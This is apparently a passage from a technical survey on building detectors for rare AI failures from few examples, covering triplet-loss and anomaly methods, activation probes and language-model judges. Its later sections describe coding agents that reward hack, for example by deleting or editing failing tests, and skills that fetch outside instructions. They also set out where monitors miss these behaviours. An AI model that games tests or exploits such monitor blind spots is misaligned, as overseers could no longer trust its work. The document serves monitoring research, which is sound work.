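Wilkie and colleagues train the network with online triplet mining, which forms triplets from the embeddings after the network encodes a balanced batch, instead of choosing them beforehand. With two classes and a batch of 256, there are more than four million valid triplets (256 anchors × 127 examples of the same class × 128 of the other). Only triplets that violate the margin contribute to the loss, so training concentrates on the examples that the network still confuses. They also tried using only the hardest triplet for each anchor, which did worse on the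 dataset where they compared the two methods, possibly because the hardest triplets often contain mislabelled or atypical examples.

The detector classifies a new record by majority vote among its nearest examples in the whole training set. With 10,000 normal records and only a few attacks stored, a single stored attack surrounded by normal records cannot win the vote, which keeps false alarms low. The rule also requires attacks of the same type to lie close together, because a new attack whose nearest examples are one known attack and four normal records would be classified as normal.

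With ten examples of each attack type, this rule flagged 0.025% of normal traffic. With a balanced reference set it flagged 27%, although Wilkie and colleagues did not retune the settings they had chosen for the unbalanced set. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings flagged 19% with rebalancing and labelled practically everything normal without it.

The next table compares the method with RENOIR, which also uses triplets, and with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal records and flags any record it reconstructs badly. Wilkie and colleagues report recall averaged over the attack and normal classes. The table gives recall for attacks alone, calculated from those averages and the false-positive rates.

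| Method, with 10 examples per attack type | CICIDS2017: attacks caught | CICIDS2017: normal traffic flagged | Lycos2017: attacks caught | Lycos2017: normal traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online triplet mining | 84% | 0.01% | 97% | 0.15% |
| RENOIR | 79% | 3.2% | 98% | 0.66% |
| Autoencoder | 59% | 0.8% | 46% | 2.0% |

The low false-positive rates are impressive, but they come from training on ten examples per attack type, which is 40 attacks in the first dataset and 110 in the second. Wilkie and colleagues also excluded the rarest attack types because results for them would have been too noisy. When the task was to name the type of attack in CICIDS2017, a nearest-neighbour vote on the original features did slightly better than the trained network with 10 or 20 examples per type. The network did slightly better only with 40 or more.

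### Training on normal examples alone

A developer with no examples of failures can train on normal examples and flag whatever lies far from them. *FewSOME* (Belton, Hagos and colleagues, 2023) did this with about 30 normal images. It moves their embeddings close together and scores a new image mainly by its distance to the nearest of those embeddings.

The obvious danger is that a network can bring all the embeddings together by giving every input the same output. Anomalies would then get that output too, so the detector could not find them. This is known as representational collapse, or embedding collapse. FewSOME counters it by adding a second distance to the loss:

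D(r) = Σ ‖f(r) − f(r_k)‖ + α·‖f(r) − a‖

The sum covers one to three other normal images, r_k. The fixed point a is the embedding of one normal image before training, and α weights the second distance. A network whose weights all shrink to zero no longer has a low loss, because its outputs are then far from a. The method also removes the constant terms from the network's layers, because they could let the network output a for every input. Without the fixed point, the training loss fell to nearly zero almost immediately, a sign of collapse. Adding the fixed point raised the AUROC by up to 60% for one type of factory product.

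FewSOME reached an AUROC of 0.980 on handwritten digits and 0.766 on small photographs. In each test, one class of image counted as normal and all the others as anomalies. DeepSVDD, an older method trained on 5,000 to 6,000 normal images, scored 0.924 and 0.648. When a fifth of its supposedly normal examples were anomalies, FewSOME still scored 0.937 and 0.737.

Training on normal examples alone works best when normal cases vary little, as with Bromley and colleagues' signatures. FewSOME did worse on photographs than on digits, which vary less. A detector trained only on normal traffic also flags harmless requests that are unusual, such as one in a rare language. For agents, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that someone must verify the successful runs used as references, and that these runs can go out of date as agents and tasks change.

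### Collapse when both classes are present

Training can collapse even with labelled positives. Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) extends learning from pairs by comparing each example with all the others in its batch and pulling it towards those of its own class. When almost the whole batch is negative, nearly all the pulling is between negatives. The network can then achieve most of the possible reduction in loss by placing all the examples together, including the positives.

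*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) compared SupCon with class-weighted cross-entropy on separate sets of animal, insect and plant images. SupCon did better when imbalance was mild, and the two methods performed equally well when between 7.5% and 10% of the images were positive. At 5%, SupCon's embeddings collapsed. On a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was 62.6% on insects and 56.2% and 54.4% on the other two sets.

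Collapse can also occur in few-shot training. Sarkar, Sen and Banerjee (2026), in *BayPrAnoMeta*, trained networks to recognise defects in factory products from five normal images, then added a supervised contrastive loss. The AUROC fell for 13 of the 14 products, including from 0.984 to 0.490 for bottles and from 0.995 to 0.394 for tiles. In plots of the embeddings, defective and normal items overlapped. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to incomplete information about the defects, since the type of defect in each test was absent from training. A network trained jointly across different products, with the same contrastive loss, scored 0.889 on bottles. Its wider range of examples may have prevented the collapse, though the experiments used a single random seed.

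Wilkie and colleagues' results may contain a similar failure. On CICIDS2017, their method's average F1 score was 0.956 with 20 examples per attack type, 0.861 with 40 and 0.961 with 80. Average recall and precision also dropped with 40 examples, and all three figures are consistent with two of the ten training runs having produced a detector that never flags anything. Developers should therefore train several times and check whether known positives and negatives are still separated.

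### Pulling scores apart

Other methods train the detector to output a score directly, using a few known anomalies and a large unlabelled set that they treat as normal. DevNet, which Guansong Pang, Chunhua Shen and Anton van den Hengel introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019), measures each score against a reference. It draws random numbers from a bell curve, takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes how far the score s(x) deviates:

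dev(x) = (s(x) − μ) / σ

L = (1 − y)·|dev(x)| + y·max(0, 5 − dev(x))

For an unlabelled example (y = 0), DevNet's penalty grows as the score moves away from the mean in either direction. For a known anomaly (y = 1), the penalty is zero only when the score is at least five standard deviations above the mean, so an anomaly at two standard deviations has a penalty of 3. DevNet fills half of each batch with known anomalies. In the original tests, it matched or beat the best competing methods with 75% to 88% fewer labelled anomalies.

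*Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) applied the idea to images. DevNet and three other methods that used a few labelled anomalies did substantially better than two methods trained without any. So even a few confirmed cases are worth including in training, at least when later anomalies look somewhat like them.

PReNet, a later method by Pang and colleagues, trains a network to score pairs of examples. The network learns to give a high score to two anomalies, an intermediate score to an anomaly and an unlabelled example, and a low score to two unlabelled examples. To score a new case, PReNet pairs it with known anomalies and with unlabelled examples, then averages the scores.

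DeepSAD, from Lukas Ruff and colleagues' *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), trains a network f to place unlabelled examples near a fixed centre, c, and known anomalies far from it. The penalty for an unlabelled example is its squared distance from the centre, ‖f(x) − c‖². The penalty for a known anomaly is the inverse, 1/‖f(x) − c‖², multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, an anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 has a penalty of 10, while one at 4 has a penalty of 0.25. Without labelled anomalies, the method reduces to DeepSVDD. The loss pushes anomalies away from the centre in any direction, so they need not resemble one another.

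### How TripletAD trains

TripletAD combines triplets with a score. Its encoder converts an existing embedding into 32 numbers, z, and a final layer called the scoring head turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = σ(w·z + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range, and w and b are weights that training adjusts.

In each epoch, or pass through the data, every example serves once as the anchor of a triplet. The program then picks a random second example from the anchor's class and a random example from the other class, so every triplet contains at least one anomaly. With 9,900 normal examples and 100 anomalies, each anomaly appears on average 99 times per epoch in triplets with a normal anchor and about two times in triplets with an anomalous anchor. Ordinary training would use it once per epoch. Over 150 epochs, the network processes each anomaly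 about 15,000 times.

The anchor is normal in 99% of these triplets, so training mostly pulls normal examples together and pushes anomalies away from them. It only occasionally pulls two anomalies together, which should make the method more tolerant of varied anomalies than the triplet loss alone might suggest.

The complete loss has three terms:

J = L_triplet + λ₁·L_PCE + λ₂·L_RC

The first is the usual triplet loss with a margin of 1. The second, partial cross-entropy, rewards high scores for anomalous anchors:

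L_PCE = −(1/B)·Σ log s(x_a), summed over the anomalous anchors only

B is the number of triplets in the batch, normally 256. At a prevalence of 1%, a batch has two or three anomalous anchors on average, so this term has little influence. Normal anchors contribute nothing to it, because some may be unnoticed anomalies.

The third term, relative contrast, compares average scores. Apart from its anchor, each triplet contains exactly one anomaly and one normal example. If m₊ is the average score of those anomalies across the batch and m₋ is the average score of those normal examples, then

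L_RC = max(0, 1 − (m₊ − m₋))

If the anomalies average 0.7 and the normal examples 0.2, the penalty is 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty reaches zero only if every anomaly scores 1 and every normal example scores 0. Even so, this term pushes down the scores of anomalies mislabelled as normal less strongly than ordinary cross-entropy does. If a mislabelled jailbreak scores 0.99, cross-entropy pushes w·z + b down with a strength proportional to 0.99, close to the maximum. Under relative contrast, the strength is proportional to 0.99 × 0.01, about a hundredth as much. However, the triplet loss still pulls the jailbreak towards the normal examples.

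Wadhwa and Nath train the encoder with the triplet loss alone for the first 50 epochs. For the next 100, they train the encoder and the scoring head together on all three loss terms, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.25 for every dataset. The trained detector scores a case in 0.17 milliseconds on one processor thread.

### Where TripletAD leads

Wadhwa and Nath compared TripletAD with six other methods, five of which appear in the table below. They took eight text and image datasets in which 5% of cases were anomalies and removed anomalies to lower the prevalence to 2% and 1%. On the speech data, where the prevalence is naturally 1.65%, they varied only the number of anomalies used in training. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over five random splits of the data.

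| Test | TripletAD | SupCon | DeepSAD | DevNet | PReNet | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images, 5% anomalies | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.535 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Text and images, 2% | 0.346 | 0.329 | 0.326 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Text and images, 1% | 0.244 | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Speech, 43 training anomalies | 0.394 | 0.275 | 0.073 | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
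| Speech, 32 training anomalies | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Speech, 21 training anomalies | 0.252 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.113 |
| Speech, 10 training anomalies | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.032 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

TripletAD's average at 1% was 20% above DevNet's, and on speech with 43 training anomalies it was 43% above the best rival. It did not lead at 5%, where DeepSAD came first, or on speech with ten training anomalies. Wadhwa and Nath did not test fewer than ten, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work for a developer with one, three or five confirmed cases.

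Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that TripletAD wins because it handles scarce training anomalies better. They removed anomalies from the training data but left the test sets at 5%. With 27 to 87 training anomalies, about the same as in the 1% experiment, TripletAD scored 0.445 and DevNet 0.448. TripletAD beat DevNet in only nine of 21 such comparisons. Its lead at 1% may therefore come as much from the test sets, which contained only 9 to 29 anomalies each, as from its training rule. It did beat SupCon in all 21 comparisons and DeepSAD and CatBoost in 20.

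Unlike DevNet, standard SupCon uses ordinary shuffled batches. When Wadhwa and Nath gave it balanced batches, its average at 1% rose from 0.215 to 0.251, slightly above TripletAD's 0.244. Its score on speech rose from 0.275 to 0.323, still well below TripletAD's 0.394. TripletAD did better than balanced SupCon in 51 of 74 combinations of dataset and setting and worse in 22, but its average advantage was only 0.011. Much of the benefit seems to come from making sure every batch contains anomalies, which developers can add to most existing methods with little work.

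Wadhwa and Nath also removed parts of TripletAD on six datasets where it performs well. The full method averaged 0.693. Removing relative contrast reduced this to 0.665, while removing partial cross-entropy or the first training stage reduced it only to 0.689 and 0.687, respectively. With the triplet loss alone, the average fell to 0.186. This drop came from the scoring head, which had received no training and gave close to arbitrary scores, rather than from a collapse of the embeddings. A nearest-neighbour vote on the same embeddings might have worked much better.

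### Finding the step where an agent failed

Most steps in a failed agent run are normal, so finding the decisive error is also an imbalanced problem. Zhang and colleagues' experts found these errors laborious to label. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids most of that work by inserting one error at a known step into an otherwise correct run.

Wadhwa and Nath used 1,210 of its traces: 311 from agents doing simulated household tasks in text, and 899 from groups of agents answering questions about videos. They converted each step, including the result the agent received, into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then trained a separate detector for each kind of agent on 70% of the traces, treating the inserted error as the anomaly. They excluded the steps after the error from training because the error might have affected them. At test time, the detector scored every step and predicted that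 the highest-scoring one was the error.

| Method | All 363 test traces | Household tasks | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripletAD | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSAD | 65.3% | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| SupCon | 64.8% | 79.4% | 59.8% |
| DevNet | 60.6% | 63.7% | 59.6% |
| CatBoost | 58.3% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Random choice | 35.6% | 3.3% | 46.7% |

The overall figure combines two very different kinds of trace. Household traces have 30 steps on average, so 79.6% is far better than chance, but SupCon did just as well. Video traces have only two or three steps, so a random choice is right almost half the time. The training data also contained about 218 labelled errors for the household agents and 629 for the video agents, many more than a handful. The detector only chooses a step in a run already known to have failed, and does not decide whether a run failed.

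Wadhwa and Nath also quote the benchmark creators' results with language-model judges, which scored up to 73.9% on text traces and 64.4% on video traces. These results are not directly comparable with TripletAD's. The judges had no training examples, while TripletAD learned from hundreds of labelled errors in the same benchmark. The judges' text figure covers 16 benchmarks, not just the household tasks, and their tests included many traces missing from the public release. However, the judges could read the whole trace, while TripletAD scores each step separately.

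Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests on natural failures, language-model judges identified the right step in 3.5% to 25.5% of cases, depending on the prompting method and the set of failures. Part of the improvement since then probably comes from newer models, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show how much easier inserted errors are.

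*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether judges do badly because they lack the ability or because they fail to express information already in their internal activations. Even if the information is there, it may be hard to extract. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's raw activations separated the steps that caused failures from other steps only to a limited extent, so they trained an encoder on those activations with a contrastive loss and a ranking loss, much as TripletAD does with text embeddings.

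## Activation probes and language-model judges

The detectors described so far learn to represent cases from the developer's own examples, or adapt a small existing encoder to them. A large language model has already learned far more about fraud, deceit and sabotage from its training text. A developer with ten positive examples can use that knowledge by training a probe on the model's activations or by prompting a language model to act as a judge.

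### How a probe works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, an activation vector, for every token. To build a probe, the developer runs each labelled example through the model, saves the vectors from one layer and pools them into a single vector. The simplest way to pool them is to average over all S tokens:

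a = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_S) / S

The developer then fits a logistic regression, which gives each case the score θ·a + b. Fitting changes only the weights θ and the constant b, not the language model. A provider that monitors its own model needs no extra computation to get the activations, because the model already computes them while writing its answer.

Averaging token scores can hide a brief failure. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token trace each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. Taking the highest token score would catch the failure, but a single alarming word in a harmless conversation would also produce a high score. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compromises by averaging the eight highest token scores.

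An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two sets of weights, θ_q for importance and θ_v for evidence:

w_s = exp(θ_q·a_s) / Σ exp(θ_q·a_t), summed over all tokens t

score = Σ w_s·(θ_v·a_s), summed over all tokens s

The best way to pool activations across tokens depends on the task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention probes and averages did well, while probes on the last token alone consistently did badly. But in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found at OpenAI that an average over scaled vectors did much worse than the last token. A developer with ten positive examples cannot set aside enough of them to compare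 the options. Plain averaging did best on McKenzie and colleagues' smallest training sets, so it is a reasonable default.

Choosing which layer to probe is a similar problem. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 50 of the same model and note that nobody knows the best layer in advance.

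### Prototypes inside the model

One of the probes that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested needs no fitting at all. The cosine-similarity probe averages the pooled vectors of the known positives and those of the known negatives, then compares a new case with both averages:

score = cos(a, ā₊) − cos(a, ā₋)

This is the prototype rule from image recognition, applied to activations. If u, p₊ and p₋ are the three vectors scaled to length 1, then

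score = u·(p₊ − p₋) = ½·(‖u − p₋‖² − ‖u − p₊‖²)

The score is half the difference between the squared distances to the two prototypes, so a case scores above zero when it lies closer to the positive one. The language model takes the place of the trained encoder. Like any method that represents the positives with a single prototype, this one works badly when they are of very different kinds.

### One to ten positives

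In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether many negatives can make up for a lack of positives. They trained probes to recognise spam from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers on MASK from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They used either equal numbers of positives and negatives, or all the available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers) with class weights to compensate for the imbalance.

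The comparison covered 13 probe designs: linear probes, cosine-similarity probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features, each with four ways of pooling, plus an attention probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. The text messages are a separate spam dataset used to test probes trained on the emails.

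| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives give useful but modest gains on familiar data, and these gains mostly fade once there are 50 positives. A simple calculation suggests why. For a probe based on the difference between class averages, the error in that difference is proportional to √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, if the examples are independent and both classes are equally spread out. With five positives, increasing the negatives from 5 to 1,750 cuts the square root from 0.63 to 0.45. With 100 positives, increasing them from 100 to 1,750 cuts it only from 0.14 to 0.10.

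On text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall at both sizes. The probe may have learned more from them about ordinary office email than about spam. A detector whose normal examples all come from one product will probably have a similar problem when it is used on another.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write extra spam based on the one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling worked best. Going to 10 or 20 times the original number generally hurt, especially when there were very few real examples, and some of the generated emails were nearly alike. The cosine-similarity probe got worse the most, probably because many similar emails shift its positive prototype. Probes on sparse autoencoder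 features kept improving even at 20 times.

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, probes on larger models generally did better with one to ten positive examples. The trend was uneven, and on the text messages the probe on the model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) beat the probe on the one with 4 billion. If the trend holds for subtler concepts than spam, probes should become easier to train from few examples as models grow.

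The spam test is easier than a real search for failures would be. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe can extract information the model has, so they kept only the emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted. The same prompt would have scored 100% on the test set. The result therefore cannot show that a probe beats a judge, or that either works on emails that Gemma cannot classify reliably. For the honesty test, they likewise used only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

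The test set was small and half of its cases were positive, so it cannot be used to measure performance at the much stricter thresholds that heavy traffic requires. The averages also cover the five designs that did best on the reported tests, whereas a developer with three confirmed cases would have to pick one design without knowing those results.

### Asking a judge

A prompt for a judge usually contains a definition of the failure, the case itself and instructions for the answer. In a zero-shot prompt there are no labelled examples, so a developer can start before confirming a single positive. To get a score instead of a yes or no, the developer can ask for a probability or use the model's own probabilities for its next word:

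score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) used both activation probes and language-model judges to detect reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a good grade without doing the task, for example by deleting a test that its program fails.

A few-shot prompt includes labelled examples, which, unlike training examples, do not change the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompt examples as activating relevant knowledge that a model already has. Two jailbreaks in a prompt can show the judge what the developer counts as a jailbreak, but no training step corrects the judge if it generalizes wrongly from them.

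Prompt examples also take up space in the judge's context. A probe can learn from 1,750 normal emails, while a judge would have to reprocess them all for every new case. Five example traces of 5,000 tokens each would add 25,000 tokens to every call. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of language inference, cites recent findings that extra examples do not consistently help, especially in smaller models, because they can add noise and dilute the useful ones.

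### What a few examples do for a judge

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as judges on 1,505 pairs of answers, each with one misbehaving and one harmless answer to the same request. The misbehaviour included insecure code, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and gaming an evaluation. The best judges missed fewer than 10% of the misbehaving answers and the worst missed about 70%. Judges that missed fewer generally raised more false alarms.

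For four of the judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, Yang and colleagues also added a few labelled examples to the prompt.

| Judge | Missed, no examples | Missed, with examples | False alarms, no examples | False alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 18% | 32% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 11% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 30% | 39% | 29% |

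For the first three judges, the examples mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other, much as moving a threshold would. Only Qwen3-14B clearly improved. Asking for quoted evidence led to a similar tradeoff, with Gemini-2.5-Flash missing only 7% of harmful answers but raising false alarms on 58% of harmless ones. False-alarm rates are this high partly because every harmless answer responds to a request that also produced a harmful one.

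Few-shot prompting helped even less in a test on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular task. In *Cross-Layer Misalignment Detection in Agent Skills*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for misaligned skills, whose descriptions do not match their contents. One was described as a small programming helper but fetched instructions from an outside website. The test set contained 1,444 real skills, of which 294 were misaligned. The table gives the F1 score for the misaligned class with zero, two and five labelled examples in the prompt. Foundation-Sec is a model specialised in computer security, and both models have 8 billion parameters.

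| Model | 0 examples | 2 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 0.032 | 0.145 | 0.007 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, prompt only | 0.026 | 0.143 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after contrastive training | 0.511 | 0.788 | 0.778 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B after contrastive training | 0.623 | 0.817 | 0.812 |

With prompts alone, both models classified nearly every skill as aligned, and five examples worked worse than two. The training in the lower rows needed no labelled misaligned skills because Zhang, Gao and colleagues created mismatches by swapping or corrupting the descriptions of skills from a public marketplace, much as Advani paired tasks with the wrong plans. They had first trained the models further on about 248,000 skill packages to familiarize them with the format.

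The F1 scores exaggerate the gap because they depend on the threshold. Another security model, RedSage, also had an F1 of only 0.144 from prompting, but its AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.744 for the trained Llama. It ranked misaligned skills above aligned ones fairly often but still answered "aligned" almost every time. A developer with some labelled cases could set a better threshold and close part of the F1 gap without any training. The experiment also tested only small models, so it is weak evidence of how a leading model would do with the same prompts.

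### Judging traces together

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) used stronger models to judge longer cases. Its TRACE benchmark has 517 traces of coding agents, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the traces, which average 26 messages, and three software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it saw one trace at a time and up to 63% when it saw several together.

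Despite the measure's misleading name, Deshpande and colleagues define it as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean traces, so 45% is not the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 caught. On all 517 traces, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and a coin flip would score about 50%. On single traces, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged only hacks but missed most of them. It also gained the most from seeing ten traces at once, 34 percentage points.

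Unlike the examples in few-shot prompting, the other traces in a group had no labels. The judge could compare them, as a Siamese network compares a new case with its references. Judges also got better at naming the type of hack as the share of clean traces rose to 90%, the highest that Deshpande and colleagues tried. That is encouraging for rare failures, since developers have plenty of normal traces to fill a group. But if one trace in a thousand is a hack, about 99% of groups of ten contain none, and a judge looking for the odd one out might flag something anyway.

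On single traces, judges often accepted a hack because the user in the trace had accepted it or because the agent had been open about what it did. They were much better at spotting altered tests than at spotting hacks that require the judge to understand what the user wanted, such as passing off padded code as good work.

Quan and colleagues tested six newer or cheaper judges in October 2026 on 5,021 cases from six sources, including all of TRACE. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash each had an AUROC of 0.96 overall. On the two sources with long agent traces, TRACE and MALT (from the evaluation group METR), their AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.88. Gemini classified 82.5% of these traces correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have classified at least two-thirds of TRACE correctly, which is far better than the January results suggest. The two studies used different models and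 prompts, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

With a threshold of 50 on the judges' 0–100 scale, Gemini flagged 2.2% of clean cases and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%. A zero-shot judge needs no labels to start, but the developer still needs labelled examples to measure how often it flags clean cases. None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026.

A better model will not help if the trace lacks the evidence. A trace shows what an agent attempted but may not show whether the attempt changed its grade. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a judge 40 traces without any record of what happened on the host computer or how the grade was produced. The judge missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, though the sample was small.

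### Asking first, then probing

Tillman and Mossing combined the two approaches in a method they call prompted probing. The developer puts each case in a prompt that asks a question about it, such as whether it contains violence, then trains a probe on the model's activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question directs the model's processing towards the concept, and the probe learns from labelled examples how to classify the resulting activations.

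On a version of ChatGPT-4o, asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better once they had enough training data. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when a provider can spare the extra computation, because it needs fewer labeled examples and generalizes better to different kinds of text. They always balanced the training data, so they did not test training with few positives and many negatives.

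They also reduced computation by putting the question after the passage, so the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every category. For a 5,000-token passage and 20 questions of 50 tokens each, the model processes about 6,000 tokens instead of 101,000.

Questioning the model before probing it helps less when labels are plentiful. Jiang and colleagues had about 26,000 positive examples from a coding agent built on Qwen3-8B. Probes applied after asking the model whether it had been truthful reached an AUROC of 0.990 to 0.993, measured within each programming problem. A probe on activations recorded while the model wrote the code reached 0.987 and took about a tenth of the time.

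### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods for a developer with a handful of confirmed cases.

| | Learned similarity | Activation probe | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positives to start | A few references, plus many related examples to train the encoder | One to ten for simple concepts, probably more for subtle ones | None |
| Cost per case | One pass through a small encoder | A few milliseconds or less if the activations exist | Another pass through a large model |
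| Access needed | Text | The model's internal activations | Text |
| To cover a new kind of case | Add a reference | Add positives and refit | Rewrite the definition |

All three need further labelled cases for testing. The row on labels also doesn't show that examples are more useful in some cases than in others. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared contrastive fine-tuning on ten examples per category with zero-shot GPT-4 on 32 datasets in eight languages. Fine-tuning was more than five points better on two of the four tasks, about equal on one and worse at judging sentiment. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the tasks used short texts in ordinary categories, so the comparison mainly shows that ten examples per category can help more than a description when the categories are specific to one application.

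On long traces, probes take far less compute than judges. In *MCAIR* (2026), which looks for unfaithful behaviour in agents, a probe took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds to score a case once the activations were saved, while a judge call took one to three seconds. Giving GPT-4o-mini the full trace instead of only the final answer raised the average token count from 1,160 to 4,960. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that their probes used about a millionth of the compute of judges of comparable quality. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best judge caught 55%. Many providers will therefore want to use a probe on everything and a judge on the uncertain cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for such large-scale use.

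Jiang and colleagues' comparison appears to favour probes even more, with an AUROC of 0.987 for their probe and 0.785 for Qwen3-8B as a zero-shot judge. But the probe had those 26,000 positives, and the judge had none. The judge almost matched the probe when agents could not edit the tests (0.995 versus 0.997), but it reached only 0.672 when they could, which lowered its overall score.

Many developers can't probe the model they use because online services normally return only text. To get activations, they would have to run each case through an open model, which requires another pass. Probes are also tied to one version of a model, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists staleness after model updates among their known problems. Probe scores don't come with reasons, whereas a judge can quote the suspicious step for an analyst to check, although asking for quotations also made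 Gemini-2.5-Flash raise more false alarms.

Judges that rely on a written definition have an advantage on new kinds of failure, but training them on known cases can remove it. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the share of such code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but the share of programs gaming an evaluation that it missed rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all their categories, 153,581 examples, still left it missing 70% of those programs.

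Probes can also learn their labels too narrowly. Jiang and colleagues trained some probes only on successful cheating, then tested them on every attempt to cheat where agents could edit the tests. Their AUROC was between 0.13 and 0.65, so some of these probes tended to rank cheating agents below honest ones. Probes trained on all attempts scored at least 0.96. A developer whose confirmed cases are all successful attacks may end up with the first kind of probe, and should add failed attempts to the positive examples before training.

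## Obtaining more positive examples

A developer with ten confirmed cases has four main ways to get more. A language model can write new ones, a search can find or produce them, people can label more traffic, and users or analysts can report cases after release. None of these methods gives a random sample of failures, and each misses different kinds of failure.

### Writing synthetic variants

A developer can give a language model a definition of the failure and one or two examples, then ask it for new positives and for negatives that resemble the positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that doubling a small set of real spam emails with synthetic ones helped about as much as doubling it with more real ones, but spam is a single, fairly uniform target, so the result may not hold for more varied failures.

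In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra) wrote the training conversations. The training sets ranged from 10 to 590 conversations, half of them positive, and the test sets contained 6,462 conversations of 14 kinds.

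The table gives the AUROC of probes on Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generators, when the generators' prompt described the kinds of conversation in the tests. For the last column, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of generated conversation and tested it on the other kinds.

| Target | 10 conversations | 80 conversations | 590 conversations | Transfer to other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
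| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Probes for the first two targets had made most of their gains by 80 conversations. The instruction probes kept improving up to at least 350 conversations, and with two of the generators they were still improving at 590.

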